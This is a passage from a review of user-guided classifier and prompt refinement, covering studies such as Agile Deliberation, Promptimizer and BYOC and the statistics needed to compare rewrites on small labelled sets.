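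Users could also label the records on which they disagreed with the language model judge, and the agent would propose a rewrite of the rubric to address those failures. This suited people who could recognise a mistake but couldn't see which sentence of the rubric had caused it. People who had already labelled records could ask the agent to look for patterns and inconsistencies in their labels.

Transluce no longer recommends rubric refinement as a primary workflow, but keeps the instructions for people who already have rubrics. The replacement is a plugin for coding agents (AI systems that write and run programs). In Transluce's *Analysis Plans*, the agent writes a plan that uses database queries to select records and a language model to evaluate them. The evaluation can classify records, extract information or summarise results across them, according to Transluce's *Reading Steps*. One sample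 plan summarises the mistakes in 100 records, then sorts the summaries into five to ten categories.

Users can require their approval before each evaluation runs, and they revise the plan by giving the coding agent new instructions. They therefore now mainly review a whole analysis rather than refine a rubric in conversation. Transluce has also stopped recommending handwritten rubrics, so this change is not evidence that labelled disagreements worked badly.

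### Growing a test set beside the prompt

Each of these methods produces new versions of the wording, and each new version may undo an earlier fix. Lee and Kahng (2026), in *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution*, built a system in which every label that leads to an edit also becomes a permanent test:

1. A language model generates inputs that are likely to be hard under the current prompt, and the user looks for wrong verdicts.
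2. The user explains what was wrong with a verdict, either in their own words or by choosing one of two suggestions.
3. The system generates three similar inputs for the user to label, to find out whether the explanation holds beyond the first case.
4. A model proposes an edit to the prompt, which the user can accept, change or replace.
5. The new prompt runs on every case collected so far. Another model gives provisional marks, which the user can correct.

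For the castle, step 3 could show that a reason such as "it's for children" is too broad before it becomes a rule.

Lee and Kahng asked 16 people, mostly in their mid-twenties, to write moderation prompts for a campus forum and a restaurant review site. Each person used the full system for one site and a plain prompt editor for the other, with up to ten minutes on each. They then labelled 20 real posts that neither tool had used, taken from a similar site.

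| | Plain editor | Full system |
|---|---|---|
| Average length of prompt | 81 words | 111 words |
| Prompts containing a concrete example | 2 of 16 | 9 of 16 |
| Average number of test cases | 7.9 | 14.2 |
| Test cases that exposed a wrong verdict | 26.7% | 51.9% |
| F1 score on the 20 real posts | 0.56 | 0.69 |

The improvement in F1 was statistically significant (p = 0.024). However, the plain editor lacked the generated cases, the similar inputs and the suggested edits, so the study didn't isolate the effect of the growing test set.

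A simulation shows more clearly what explanations add. Simulated users gave labels and reasons based on preferences that, unlike a real shopper's, never changed. One round of the full procedure raised accuracy from 40% to 50%, but only to 43% without the explanations and similar cases. Repeating the full procedure raised accuracy to 59% after seven rounds, where it levelled off.

### Why a few labels cannot rank close candidates

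Suppose the shopper has labelled 20 offers and the system tries several rewrites on them. A rewrite that is right on 70% of all offers will not score exactly 70% on these 20. The standard error, which measures the typical size of the chance variation, is

√(0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 20) ≈ 0.10

or about 10 percentage points.

| Randomly chosen labels | Standard error at 70% accuracy | Range containing about 95% of scores |
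|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 points | 50–90% |
| 50 | 6.5 points | 57–83% |
| 200 | 3.2 points | 64–76% |
| 1,000 | 1.4 points | 67–73% |

One rewrite may score 75% and another 70% because of a single offer. Choosing the rewrite with the highest score makes the problem worse. If ten rewrites all had a true accuracy of 70% and made unrelated mistakes, the highest score would average about 85%. Real rewrites share many mistakes, so the exaggeration is usually smaller, but the highest score is still likely to be too high.

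A specification overfits when it comes to match the accidents of its labelled examples. An extreme case is "reject pop-up castles that cost £15", which fits the label perfectly but teaches the classifier almost nothing. On all four of ProTeGi's tasks, performance on new items peaked after about three rounds. Ke and colleagues found that the competing optimiser SPO had higher accuracy than ANT-OR on the training items but was 3.7 points worse on average on new ones.

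Comparing two versions on the same items makes better use of a small set, because most items get the same verdict from both. You, Parisi and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-classifier*, recommend McNemar's test, which ignores those items. If the new version fixes c verdicts and breaks b, the test computes

(b − c)² ÷ (b + c)

and a result above 3.84 is significant at the usual 5% level. LEDGER's 79 fixes and 37 breaks on hate speech give 15.2, which is clear evidence of improvement. The simple list of rules, with 89 fixes and 96 breaks, gives 0.3.

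An exact version of the test is more reliable when only a few verdicts change. For the shopper's 20 labels, it would require at least six fixes and no breaks. If a rewrite fixes 10% of all offers and breaks 5%, a real gain of 5 points, detecting that gain four times out of five would take about 460 labels.

A shopper will rarely have enough labels to choose between similar rewrites by score. They can use the labels to reject rewrites with large failures, then read the rest and pick the one that matches what they mean. The system should also try fewer rewrites and hold out a test set for a final check. You et al. recommend this kind of check before a classifier goes into use.

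### Why hard examples cannot measure everyday accuracy

More labels do not help if they come from the wrong items. Suppose the shopper is comparing two versions of the specification for a catalogue in which 10% of the items are hard to classify and the rest are easy.

| | Accuracy on hard offers | Accuracy on easy offers | Accuracy on the whole catalogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | 60% | 99% | 95.1% |
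| Version B | 80% | 95% | 93.5% |

A test set of hard offers understates the accuracy of both versions. It also ranks them in the wrong order, because it contains none of the tents that version B has started to reject.

Tests made from old mistakes have another bias. Say two versions of the specification are both 90% accurate and make unrelated errors. If the shopper tests them on 20 offers that the first version got wrong, the first scores 0% and the second about 90%. The specification appears to have improved enormously, although its accuracy hasn't changed. The growing test set in Lee and Kahng's system has a milder form of this bias, because about half its cases exposed a wrong verdict at some point. It is good for checking that old problems haven't returned, but the percentage it displays doesn't estimate accuracy in use.

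Even a separate test set can mislead if its mix of items is unusual. Unfair terms make up about 11% of the collection of contract clauses behind LEDGER's third test, but 49% of the test. With the policy alone, the classifier's precision on the test was 69%. If it caught the same share of unfair clauses and raised false alarms at the same rate in the full collection, its precision would be 22%, because there would be far more fair clauses to flag by mistake. The true figure is probably between the two, since Badhe and Tiwari chose fair clauses for the test with wording that tends to cause false alarms.

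The simplest solution is to keep a random sample for measuring accuracy and a separate collection of hard cases for catching old mistakes. If a random sample contains too few hard offers, the shopper can sample each group separately and weight the results by the group's share of the catalogue. For version A, this gives an accuracy of 0.1 × 60% + 0.9 × 99% = 95.1%. The shopper has to fix the groups in advance, for example by product type, and pick offers at random within each. Otherwise, the weights cannot correct for how the offers were picked.

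## How much did classifiers improve when real users labelled borderline cases?

In two studies, real users labelled ambiguous examples and used the results to revise a written specification. Average F1 scores rose by roughly 5 to 11 points. However, the users also wrote comments, chose between suggested distinctions and relied on automatic rewriting, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the labels.

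### Agile Modeling: 600 labels and no specification

An earlier system, described in *Agile Modeling* (Stretcu, Vendrow and colleagues, 2023), trained a classifier directly on a user's labels. Fourteen people each used it to build one image classifier, for categories such as "gourmet tuna" and "healthy dish". The categories left plenty to personal judgement. Even for "stop sign", one person counted only real signs in traffic, not drawings or stickers.

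Each person began with a few phrases, such as "seared tuna" for what belonged in the category and "canned tuna" for what didn't. The system searched a large pool for matching images, and the person labelled 100 of them. A small neural network trained on those labels, then selected another 100 images to label by uncertainty sampling. Five of these rounds brought the total to 600 labels and took about 24 minutes, including training. The final classifiers scored 16% higher than a model that had only the category's name, on a measure that combines precision across all levels of recall.

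Stretcu and colleagues also trained classifiers on labels from paid crowd workers, who had read the user's descriptions of difficult cases. For the seven hardest categories, 600 labels from the user worked better than 3,000 from the crowd. The user also labelled the test images, so the test measured how well each classifier matched that person's view. Careless work by the crowd may explain some of the gap, but the result also suggests that the users' labels contained distinctions missing from their instructions.

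But nobody can read or edit a neural network, so a user who wants to exclude tuna sandwiches has to label enough sandwiches for the network to learn the pattern.

### How Agile Deliberation works

In *Agile Deliberation*, Wang, Stretcu and colleagues (2025) replaced the trained network with a specification that a vision-language model (a language model that also accepts images) applies to each image. They first analysed 20 specifications by professional content moderators and interviewed five moderators. The moderators usually found it easy to write a first version but hard to find images that tested it. Similarity searches returned images that looked alike but weren't ambiguous, and search ideas from language models didn't account for how often real images are cropped, blurred or cluttered.

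In the first of the system's two stages, called scoping, a language model splits the category into at most three parts and suggests kinds of image that might or might not belong to each. Before labelling any images, the user looks at examples of each kind and decides whether to include it, exclude it or leave it out of the specification. For "healthy food", one specification at this stage included prepared dishes and drinks such as smoothies, and excluded processed food, raw ingredients and scenes in which food wasn't the main subject.

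The second stage repeats six steps:

1. Search. A language model describes possible borderline images, such as "salads with heavy mayo dressings", and the system retrieves 50 to 100 real images for each description.
2. Group. The system removes near-duplicates and groups images that share visual features.
3. Choose a group. It favours groups in which the user has corrected many verdicts or written many comments.
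4. Find one ambiguity. It samples 25 images from the group. For each one, a model gives a verdict, then assumes that the user disagrees and looks for a gap in the specification that could explain why. The system keeps at least five images with similar explanations, so that the whole batch concerns one question, such as how much creamy sauce is too much.
5. Label. The user marks each image in or out and sees the classifier's verdict and reasoning beside it. If they disagree with the verdict, they add a short comment, for example that this salad has too much cream but a light drizzle would be fine.
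6. Revise. A model writes five new versions of the specification. The system keeps the three that do best on the current batch, then picks the one with the highest F1 score on all the labels so far. The user can edit the result by hand.

Step 1 combines two methods of finding examples. A model invents the descriptions, which helps find unusual cases, but the images are real, so the user never has to judge something that couldn't exist.

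Step 3 is a bandit problem, named after slot machines ("one-armed bandits"). A gambler has to divide a limited number of plays between the machine that has paid best so far and machines they have hardly tried. Here a group of images "pays" when it exposes mistakes or prompts comments. The prototype gives each group a score:

score = 0.5 × mistake rate + 0.3 × comment rate + 0.15 × exploration value + 0.05 × spread of the user's ratings

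The exploration value is higher for groups with many unseen images. Suppose the user has seen five salads, corrected the verdict on three and commented on two. The first two terms for salads come to 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.42. If the user has also seen five bowls of porridge and agreed with every verdict without comment, those terms are 0 for porridge, so the next batch will probably contain salads.

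Step 4 can expose confident misreadings because the model has to argue for the opposite verdict, however sure it is. To limit false alarms, the prompt then instructs the model to judge whether the ambiguity is plausible and to drop images that are clear cases.

### Nine participants and two categories

Wang and colleagues recruited nine people from their own organisation, none of whom had worked as a content moderator. Each person did two 90-minute sessions. In one they used Agile Deliberation, and in the other they searched for borderline images and rewrote the specification themselves. One session was about healthy food and the other was about "paid to play", a real moderation category for images that promise unrealistic rewards for online entertainment. Participants spent about 45 minutes on the specification and then labelled 200 test images.

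For comparison, two automatic methods classified the same images. The first used the short initial description unchanged. The second, *Modeling Collaborator* (Toubal and colleagues, 2024), uses a language model to expand the description without asking the user anything. Its classifiers had already outperformed Agile Modeling across 15 subjective categories. Participants in the manual sessions could also consult the expanded description.

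The table shows average F1 scores.

| Category and method | Initial description | Automatic expansion | Final specification | Change from initial description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid to play, Agile Deliberation | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.59 | +0.11 |
| Paid to play, manual | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.51 | +0.08 |
| Healthy food, Agile Deliberation | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.58 | +0.10 |
| Healthy food, manual | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.79 | −0.03 |

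The comparison with automatic expansion is probably the most informative, because the same people's labels determine both scores. Agile Deliberation scored 6 points higher on "paid to play" and 8 points higher on "healthy food". Automatic expansion, like the editor model in Han and Kim's study, had no human verdicts to use.

The improvement came from higher precision, while recall fell. On healthy food, precision rose from 0.33 to 0.44 and recall fell from 0.99 to 0.84. With the initial description, the classifier accepted about 99 of every 100 images that a participant counted as healthy food, along with about 200 that didn't belong. With the final specification, it accepted about 84, along with about 107 that didn't belong. That trade-off might suit a shopper tired of irrelevant offers, but perhaps not a moderator who has to catch nearly every harmful image.

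To choose a revision, the system scores each new version only on borderline images, so a version can start rejecting ordinary healthy meals without lowering its score. This may have contributed to the fall in recall.

F1 generally rose from round to round, but not steadily. Wang and colleagues attribute some of the fluctuation to a design that favoured quick responses over a thorough search for the best wording. The small number of labels probably contributed to it too.

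### Were the two groups comparable?

It is harder to tell whether Agile Deliberation beat manual work. Once someone has worked out what they mean by healthy food, they can't start afresh with another method, so each participant used the two methods on different categories. This means that different people used each method on healthy food, with only four or five per method if the team divided them evenly.

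On healthy food, the initial description scored 0.48 for the Agile Deliberation group and 0.82 for the manual group, on the same test images. The difference came almost entirely from how participants labelled the images. If the initial description accepted 150 of the 200 images, the average precision and recall would imply that the Agile Deliberation group counted about 50 images as healthy food and the manual group about 119. The manual group apparently had a broad idea of healthy food, close to the model's default interpretation.

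Wang and colleagues compare improvements because the raw scores aren't comparable. But a group that starts at 0.82 has much less room to improve than one that starts at 0.48, so the manual group's fall of 3 points is weak evidence against manual work.

The comparison is fairer for "paid to play", because the two groups' starting scores were closer, at 0.48 and 0.43. Scores rose by 11 points with Agile Deliberation and by 8 with manual work. The final scores had a standard deviation of 5 to 6 points between participants, so a 3-point difference could easily be chance in groups this small.

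The order also reversed when the team used the finished specifications with two other models, both from the Qwen family. On paid to play, the manual specifications improved F1 by 15 points with the smaller model and 12 with the larger, while the Agile Deliberation specifications improved it by 6 and 10. On healthy food, the Agile Deliberation specifications improved F1 by 5 points with each model, while the manual ones made no difference with one and lowered it by 5 points with the other. However, the two groups' starting scores on healthy food were again very different.

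Another difficulty is that participants labelled the 200 test images after they had finished their specifications, so part of the measured improvement could come from users adopting the system's suggestions. Someone who had never thought about raw vegetables might agree to exclude them during scoping, then reject every basket of vegetables in the test. Their F1 score would rise relative to the initial description because their own view had moved closer to the specification. Labelling afterwards is still reasonable if working on a specification helps people decide what they want, because earlier labels would record a view they no longer held.

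If suggested exclusions had a strong effect of this kind, people who used Agile Deliberation should have been stricter than the manual group in both categories. They were much stricter about "healthy food", but they seem to have accepted about a quarter more images for "paid to play". Differences between individuals explain this pattern at least as well as the suggested exclusions do. The team could measure the effect directly by having participants label the same 50 images before and after each session.

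All nine participants preferred Agile Deliberation to working manually, and they rated its effort lower (3.11 on average, compared with 4.67). In the manual sessions, they tried 7.3 searches on average and often kept to one idea, such as healthy food served with something fried. One participant said, "sometimes I don't know what is the borderline for my definitions". With Agile Deliberation, they considered a wider range of questions, including whether a dish still being prepared should count. But they found it only slightly easier to write a comprehensive definition (4.11 compared with 4.00, a difference that could easily be due to chance).

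### How Promptimizer works

Wang also led *Promptimizer* (Wang, Yurechko and Zhang, 2025), a study of a system for filtering social media comments. The study starts from the observation that people's needs change as they use a filter. At first they have only a vague idea of what they want and find it easiest to react to examples. Later they notice particular mistakes and would rather explain what is wrong than label dozens more comments.

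A Promptimizer specification has an overall description, a list of criteria for comments to catch, a list of criteria for comments to leave alone, and four labelled examples. The system classifies each comment five times, in batches of five that it shuffles between runs, and takes the majority verdict. Comments with split votes are the first candidates for labelling. If there are too few, the system favours comments the filter caught, because the comments a user wants to catch are usually rare.

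The user writes a short description and labels 20 comments. The system then revises the specification as follows:

1. It finds the comments that the current specification gets wrong, and a language model suggests a reason for each mistake.
2. It groups mistakes with similar reasons.
3. For each group, the model proposes an edit. It may add or change a criterion in either list, but it may not rewrite the whole text.
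4. The system tests the proposals on the labelled comments and shows the best ones to the user.

From then on, the user can guide revisions without giving more labels. They can pick one mistake and correct the model's explanation of it, choose a pattern that covers several mistakes, or edit the description directly. For example, if the camping shopper rejected a play tent, they could change the model's explanation from "too cheap" to "it's a toy" before the system changed any criteria. This resolves the ambiguity when a label could have several reasons.

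### A comparison with automatic optimisation

Wang, Yurechko and Zhang tested the system with 16 students from universities in the United States and Britain. Each student chose one of two deliberately vague categories: political comments that spread hate towards people "because of who they are", or comments that share rich cultural knowledge about food. The students imagined that they were managing a YouTube channel and labelled 200 of its comments before they saw any filter. Of these comments, 20 were for training, 80 were for finding later mistakes and 100 formed the test set. At least 10 of the training comments had split the vote.

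The study compared Promptimizer with ProTeGi, an automatic prompt optimiser adapted to use the same voting classifier. In the first part, each method built a filter from the same 20 labels. In the second part, both started from the filter Promptimizer had built. The student guided three revisions with Promptimizer, while ProTeGi ran three more rounds without the student's input.

The paper's table of results appears to contain an error. Here are the averages as printed, with a final column showing the highest F1 score possible given the precision and recall.

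| Filter | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 | Highest possible F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promptimizer, from 20 labels | 0.570 | 0.711 | 0.507 | 0.710 | 0.592 |
| ProTeGi, from 20 labels | 0.604 | 0.652 | 0.619 | 0.707 | 0.635 |
| Promptimizer, after three guided revisions | 0.638 | 0.717 | 0.599 | 0.756 | 0.653 |
| ProTeGi, after three more rounds | 0.630 | 0.732 | 0.598 | 0.749 | 0.658 |

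When researchers average the scores of several people, the average F1 cannot exceed the harmonic mean of the average precision and the average recall. For the first row, that limit is

2 × 0.711 × 0.507 ÷ (0.711 + 0.507) = 0.592

but the printed F1 is 0.710. The other three rows break the limit too. In contrast, every figure in the accuracy column is slightly below it, as a real F1 average would be. The likeliest explanation is that someone swapped the headings of the two columns. The web version of *Promptimizer* prints the same figures, so the mistake did not come from converting the paper to another format.

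The main conclusions hold whether or not the headings are swapped. Over the three guided revisions, F1 rose by 6.8 points if they are swapped and by 4.6 if they are correct, and both increases are statistically significant (p < 0.01). The final filters from the two methods differ by less than one point in either column, which is not significant.

Most of the improvement did not require the students' guidance. Assuming the headings are swapped, ProTeGi alone raised the same starting filter's score from 0.570 to 0.630, while the guided revisions reached 0.638. The students could also look for mistakes among the 80 extra comments, while ProTeGi used only the first 20 labels.

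With 16 participants, the study could have missed a moderate benefit from guidance. If the difference in F1 between the two filters had a standard deviation of 0.10 across participants, the study would have had an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of 0.07 or 0.08, but would probably have missed one of 0.03.

The setting may also have made the students' guidance less useful than it would be in practice. They were only imagining that they ran the channel, and several corrected the first mistake they found instead of looking for an important one. One student decided while revising the filter that some earlier labels had been wrong. Because the students labelled the test comments at the start, a filter that matched a student's new view would score lower. The bias was in the opposite direction in the Agile Deliberation study, where people labelled the test images at the end.

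All 16 students preferred guiding the revisions, although they found it fairly demanding. They also thought the guided filters performed better, despite the nearly identical scores. They may have cared most about the mistakes they had chosen to fix, and fixing those might barely change the score on a test of 100 comments. But Wang, Yurechko and Zhang acknowledge that a few memorable comments, or the effort the students had put in, could have biased their ratings.

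The students disagreed about the best way to guide a revision. Some preferred to correct one mistake because they could picture which other comments the change would affect. Others doubted that one comment would generalise and chose a pattern instead. One said that going through 10 mistakes individually was fine, but that a pattern would be better for a thousand comments.

### Three weeks with YouTube creators

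Wang, Yurechko and Zhang also built Promptimizer into a tool called Puffin and gave it to ten YouTube creators for three weeks. Their channels ranged from fewer than 500 subscribers to more than a million. Each week, the creators had to make at least one new filter, check every other day which comments their filters had caught, and revise their filters at least three times.

The YouTube creators made 41 filters, 23 of which were for moderating comments such as spam, threats and speculation about the creator's relationships. The other 18 picked out comments the creator wanted to read, such as ideas for videos or questions about life in a wheelchair. A creator who covers natural disasters made a filter for people pushing conspiracy theories, which YouTube's standard controls had not handled. After labelling 20 comments, this creator found that the revised specification included several new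 criteria that reflected what the filter was meant to catch.

The trial provides good evidence that people can use the method for categories they care about. Six of the ten creators kept using Puffin or said they were interested in doing so, and most of the others said they received too few comments to need it. The evidence about accuracy is much weaker because, although the creators rated their filters favourably, the study had no held-out test set and no group using another method. The creators were also volunteers, and the instructions required them to keep revising their filters, so someone less interested in comments might give up after the first version.

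Some failures came from missing context rather than from the specification. One creator wanted to remove comments that were irrelevant to the video, but the classifier received only the comment. Another wanted to catch personal attacks, but the filter also caught insults that two viewers had aimed at each other, because it didn't have the rest of the thread. More labels would have exposed these mistakes, but fixing them required giving the classifier the missing context.

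Running the language model cost about $20 to $30 per creator each week. The team limited the initial import to each creator's latest 1,000 comments, and creators with more than 10,000 comments said the tool would have been more useful if it had covered them all. The team also tried fewer edits, because testing each edit meant rerunning the classifier on all of the user's labels. Puffin used a 2023 version of GPT-4, so the same work would probably cost less today.

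### What each comparison isolates

Each study compared complete methods that differed in several ways at once.

| Comparison | What differs between the two sides |
|---|---|
| Agile Modeling: the user's labels and the crowd's | Who gave the labels and, in one version, how many |
| Agile Deliberation and automatic expansion | Everything the user contributed (scoping choices, labels, comments and edits), as well as the rewriting procedure |
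| Agile Deliberation and manual work | How people found borderline images and revised the specification, and also which people took part |
| Promptimizer before and after the guided revisions | Three rounds of editing, with the user's guidance |
| Promptimizer and ProTeGi after three rounds | The user's guidance and the restriction to small edits |

None of these comparisons measures the benefit of choosing ambiguous examples. Agile Deliberation had no version that showed random images. In the Promptimizer study, both methods received the same 20 comments, so any benefit from choosing uncertain ones would have raised both scores. That study also didn't test the students' original descriptions, so it can't show how much the 20 labels improved the filters.

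Wang, Yurechko and Zhang could have measured both effects by adding two filters for each student, one built from the description alone and one from labels on 20 randomly chosen comments. However, the lab study would probably have understated the advantage of choosing examples, because the team had balanced the comments so that a language model classified nearly half as fitting the category. Relevant comments are usually much rarer on a real channel.

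## When does a question or a written rule work better than a label?

A question or a written rule covers more items than a label. If the shopper labels a hiking jacket "out", the system still has to work out whether boots, gloves and thermal socks are out too. It could instead ask "Does clothing count as camping equipment?", and one answer would cover all of them. The shopper could also write "no clothing" unprompted. But both require the shopper to think in the abstract. Someone who answers "no clothing" may still want down slippers for a cold tent, and only remember this on seeing a pair.

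### Five minutes to explain a preference

Li and colleagues made the broadest comparison of these formats, in the study that supplied the tennis and email examples. Each of their 388 participants spent five minutes using one of six formats to convey to GPT-4 which online articles they would read, when they consider it acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, or what a valid email address looks like.

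| Format | What the participant did |
|---|---|
| Written prompt | Wrote a paragraph describing the preference |
| Random labelling | Labelled real articles picked at random |
| Diverse labelling | Labelled real articles drawn in turn from 15 groups |
| Generated examples | Labelled cases that GPT-4 invented to be informative |
| Yes-or-no questions | Answered questions such as "Do you enjoy reading articles about health and wellness?" |
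| Open questions | Answered questions such as what their hobbies were and why they enjoyed them |

Only the article task included labelling of real items, because the other two had no ready-made pool.

Participants then labelled a test set of 16 articles, 28 situations or 54 addresses. GPT-4 used the record of each session to estimate the probability that the person would say yes to each test item. If it estimated 80%, it scored 0.8 when the person said yes and 0.2 when they said no. For each minute of the session, the team calculated how far this score had risen above GPT-4's score with no information, then took the area under the resulting curve. A format that was informative in the first minute therefore beat one that reached the same level only at the end.

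Open questions did significantly better than written prompts on articles and email addresses, and better than both kinds of real-item labelling on articles. On the bread task, no format was significantly better than a written prompt. In the 2023 preprint, which reports the same number of participants, Li and colleagues instead stress that yes-or-no questions beat written prompts on all three tasks, although not significantly on bread. The evidence for asking questions is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular kind of question.

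The email result is also better evidence of the weakness of written prompts than of the strength of questions. Participants' paragraphs made GPT-4's predictions slightly worse than no information, so they were easy to outperform. Only the labels on invented addresses produced a significant improvement over no information. That makes sense for a technical subject, where most people can judge an address more easily than they can state the rules.

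Much of the advantage was in speed. After the full five minutes, the three formats in which GPT-4 led the interaction still generally did better, but fewer of the differences were significant. These formats would therefore help a shopper who stops after one minute more than one who spends five.

Participants in the sessions with generated examples could add as much detail as they liked to any answer, so some may have given reasons along with their labels.

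### How questions go wrong

A question can be ambiguous too. When Li and colleagues gave the same session records to a newer model, GPT-4o, open questions still did best on articles, but the email results were weaker. They attribute this to GPT-4o's sensitivity to noisy answers. For example, one participant was asked whether an address should contain a period after the @ sign. The participant said no, then accepted user@domain.edu, which GPT-4o had predicted they would reject.

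But the two answers don't conflict if the participant meant that the period was optional. GPT-4o apparently took "no" to mean that a period was forbidden. A label on the address itself would have avoided the misunderstanding.

The questioner can also get stuck on one subject. After a user showed a liking for post-apocalyptic fiction, questions from Mixtral, an open model, covered little else for more than ten turns. When the user changed the subject to running, Mixtral generated a question about articles on how running builds resilience for emergencies. Its overall results were still similar to GPT-4's, and current models are probably better at changing the subject. But the shopper's assistant could waste a session on the details of power stations and never reach van accessories. Choosing items from different groups in the pool helps prevent this.

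People generally found labelling examples or answering yes-or-no questions less demanding than writing a description. Writers overestimated how much their descriptions covered. On a scale of 1 to 7, those describing their taste in articles rated their coverage at 5.3 on average before they saw the test items and 3.9 afterwards. For the bread question, the average fell from 5.4 to 4.8.

### Writing a filter after seeing the comments

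Written prompts did much better in *End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers*, the experiment in which 37 non-programmers built moderation filters. Each participant first labelled 100 comments from videos about gun control as a test set. They then spent 15 minutes with each of three tools, in random order:

- The labelling tool used uncertainty sampling to choose comments, and trained a simple statistical classifier on the answers.
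- The rule tool removed comments that contained listed words. A rule could require words from two lists and have one exception.
- The prompt tool sent written descriptions of unwanted comments, with optional examples, to GPT-4.

The table shows the average differences between the final filters, in percentage points.

| Comparison | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts minus labels | +7.4 (not significant) | +20.5 | +14.1 |
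| Prompts minus rules | −2.3 (not significant) | +23.2 | +10.5 |
| Rules minus labels | +9.7 | −2.7 (not significant) | +3.6 (not significant) |

Prompts scored higher on F1 because they caught more of the unwanted comments, but accuracy differed by less than half a point between the tools. Participants wanted to remove about 35 of their 100 test comments on average, so the prompts' 20.5-point advantage in recall amounts to roughly seven more correct removals. For accuracy to stay about the same, the prompt filters must also have removed about seven more harmless comments. This more aggressive filtering suits someone who hates seeing abuse more than someone who worries about losing good comments.

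The experiment doesn't show that a label contains less information than a sentence, because GPT-4 could already recognize insults, while the classifier behind the labelling tool had to learn nearly everything from one person's labels. A fairer test would give the labels and the descriptions to the same language model.

The order of the tasks may also have helped the writers, who had already judged 100 comments before they described what they wanted to remove. Li and colleagues' writers had seen no test items, and their descriptions were much less useful. Writers in the filter experiment could also check their filter's decisions and revise the text. The two studies suggest that a written rule works better after its author has looked at real items, but they differ in too many ways to prove it.

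### Who preferred which tool

The 37 participants had no clear favourite tool overall, despite the difference in F1. Based on the interviews, the best tool seemed to depend on how well someone already understood their own preference.

People with an intuitive but unformed preference found labelling easiest. They could tell that a comment bothered them, but not what it had in common with other comments that did. To write a prompt or a rule, they had to find the pattern themselves, and one participant said they would "trust the algorithm finding trends more". Labelling was also the least frustrating and least mentally demanding of the three methods.

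Participants with a clear, general preference found prompts easiest. Someone who wants to remove calls for violence can say so in one sentence, whereas a keyword list would need hundreds of words and would still catch innocent uses of "shoot". Labelling annoyed these participants because they had to wait for a relevant comment to appear. One participant had a criterion in mind but complained that "there is nowhere I can label these examples".

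Keyword rules suited people who wanted to avoid a specific topic or event. One participant said they would use a short list of words to avoid news of a bombing that had affected them personally. A prompt might also remove comments on similar subjects, while a keyword rule removes only comments containing the listed words. The shopper could use a keyword rule to hide anything from a particular brand, but it would work badly for hiding anything flimsy.

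Prompts were quick to write but hard to improve. On average, participants reached 95% of their best F1 score within five minutes, and precision hardly rose after that. Participants struggled to explain fine distinctions, such as the difference between a mild insult and a harmful attack. Many began pasting misclassified comments into the prompt as examples, which amounts to labelling them. This sometimes failed too, and in one case GPT-4 still didn't remove a comment that a participant had pasted in.

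Participants also had less unpleasant material to read when they wrote prompts, reviewing 53 comments on average, compared with 127 for rules and 133 for labels. This difference matters a good deal when building a filter against abuse, but hardly at all when classifying camping offers.

### What a stated reason adds

An annotator can combine a label with a written rule by explaining why they chose the label. Hancock, Varma and colleagues tested this in *Training Classifiers with Natural Language Explanations* (2018). An annotator might label a sentence as saying that a chemical causes a disease, and give the reason that the words "due to" appear between the two names. The system turned each explanation into a small program, ran the programs on thousands of unlabelled sentences, and trained a classifier on the resulting rough labels.

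Giving 30 labels with explanations took about as long as giving 60 labels without them. The table compares the F1 scores.

| Relationship to find | 30 labels with explanations | 60 labels alone | Labels alone needed to match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people are married | 50.1 | 15.9 | 3,000–10,000 |
| A chemical causes a disease | 42.3 | 32.6 | 1,000–3,000 |
| A kinase (a type of enzyme) acts on a protein | 47.3 | 42.1 | 150–300 |

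Labels alone won in the end on all three tasks, once there were enough of them.

These gains are too large to expect from a language model today. The classifier started without the information that "his wife" indicates a marriage, so an explanation supplied something that any current model already has. But no model starts with the shopper's reason for rejecting the £15 pop-up castle. With three equally likely reasons, the system needed 1.67 further labels on average to identify the right reason. If an explanation takes about as long as one extra label, as it did in this experiment, asking for the reason is slightly quicker. With eight equally likely reasons, the system would need at least three further labels, but the shopper could still explain in one sentence.

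The reason an annotator gives for a label may not be the best rule. Hancock and colleagues searched for better versions of annotators' rules by changing one element at a time, and found one 57% of the time. One rule classified two people as married if "husband" came right before the first person's name. It was 13.6% accurate, but a version that looked for "husband" right before the second person's name was 66.2% accurate.

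Their system also discarded any rule that gave the wrong label to the example it was meant to explain. The shopper's assistant could run the same check. If the shopper rejects the castle because it's plastic, but it's listed as polyester, a rule against plastic wouldn't reject it, so the assistant should ask again.

The system can also propose the rule, so that the person only has to accept or reject it. Karamanolakis, Hsu and Gravano describe such a system, INTERVAL, in *Interactive Machine Teaching by Labeling Rules and Instances* (2024). After an expert labels an item, INTERVAL looks for rules that agree with the label and cover many other items. For a restaurant review, it might prompt a language model to complete the sentence "Overall, the experience is ...". It could then propose that every review for which the model writes "terrible" is negative.

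On six datasets, INTERVAL reached higher F1 scores with as few as ten queries than existing active learning methods did with 100. A mixture of rules and labels beat labels alone even when judging a rule took up to nine times as much effort as labelling an item. At that ratio, if the shopper takes five seconds to label an item, spending up to 45 seconds on a rule would be justified. But tasks such as spotting spam or negative reviews have broad patterns that most people accept. A rule about one shopper's taste may cover far fewer items, and so be worth less of their time.

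Karamanolakis and colleagues also found that a rule's precision mattered more than how many items it covered. The assistant should therefore propose "no toys", the narrower rule, before "nothing for children".

### Asking questions about each item

Another way to combine the formats is to show an item, ask questions about it, and then request the label. *BYOC* ("Build Your Own Classifier"; Bohra, Verkes and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that does this for personal classifiers. In the paper's illustration, a user, Alice, gets an email from her doctor about booking an appointment. The system asks whether only medical appointments are important, and Alice replies that all her appointments are. Her answer also covers university appointments, which a label for that one email would have left unsettled.

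Thirty people used the system to sort their own emails into important and unimportant. Each person first wrote descriptions of the two categories, then went through ten emails. For each email, they answered three questions, labelled the email and corrected the model's explanation of the label. The model rewrote the descriptions after each email.

Bohra and colleagues tested several ways of using this material on 300 other emails, ten from each person.

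| What the classifier received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The person's own descriptions | 66.7% |
| The same, with long emails summarised instead of cut off | 71.0% |
| Also the ten labelled emails | 74.7% |
| Also the person's explanations | 74.7% |
| Also the questions and answers | 76.7% |
| Only the rewritten descriptions | 90.0% |

The participants' own descriptions were hardly better than calling every email unimportant, which would have been right about 64% of the time because only 36% of the emails in the study were important.

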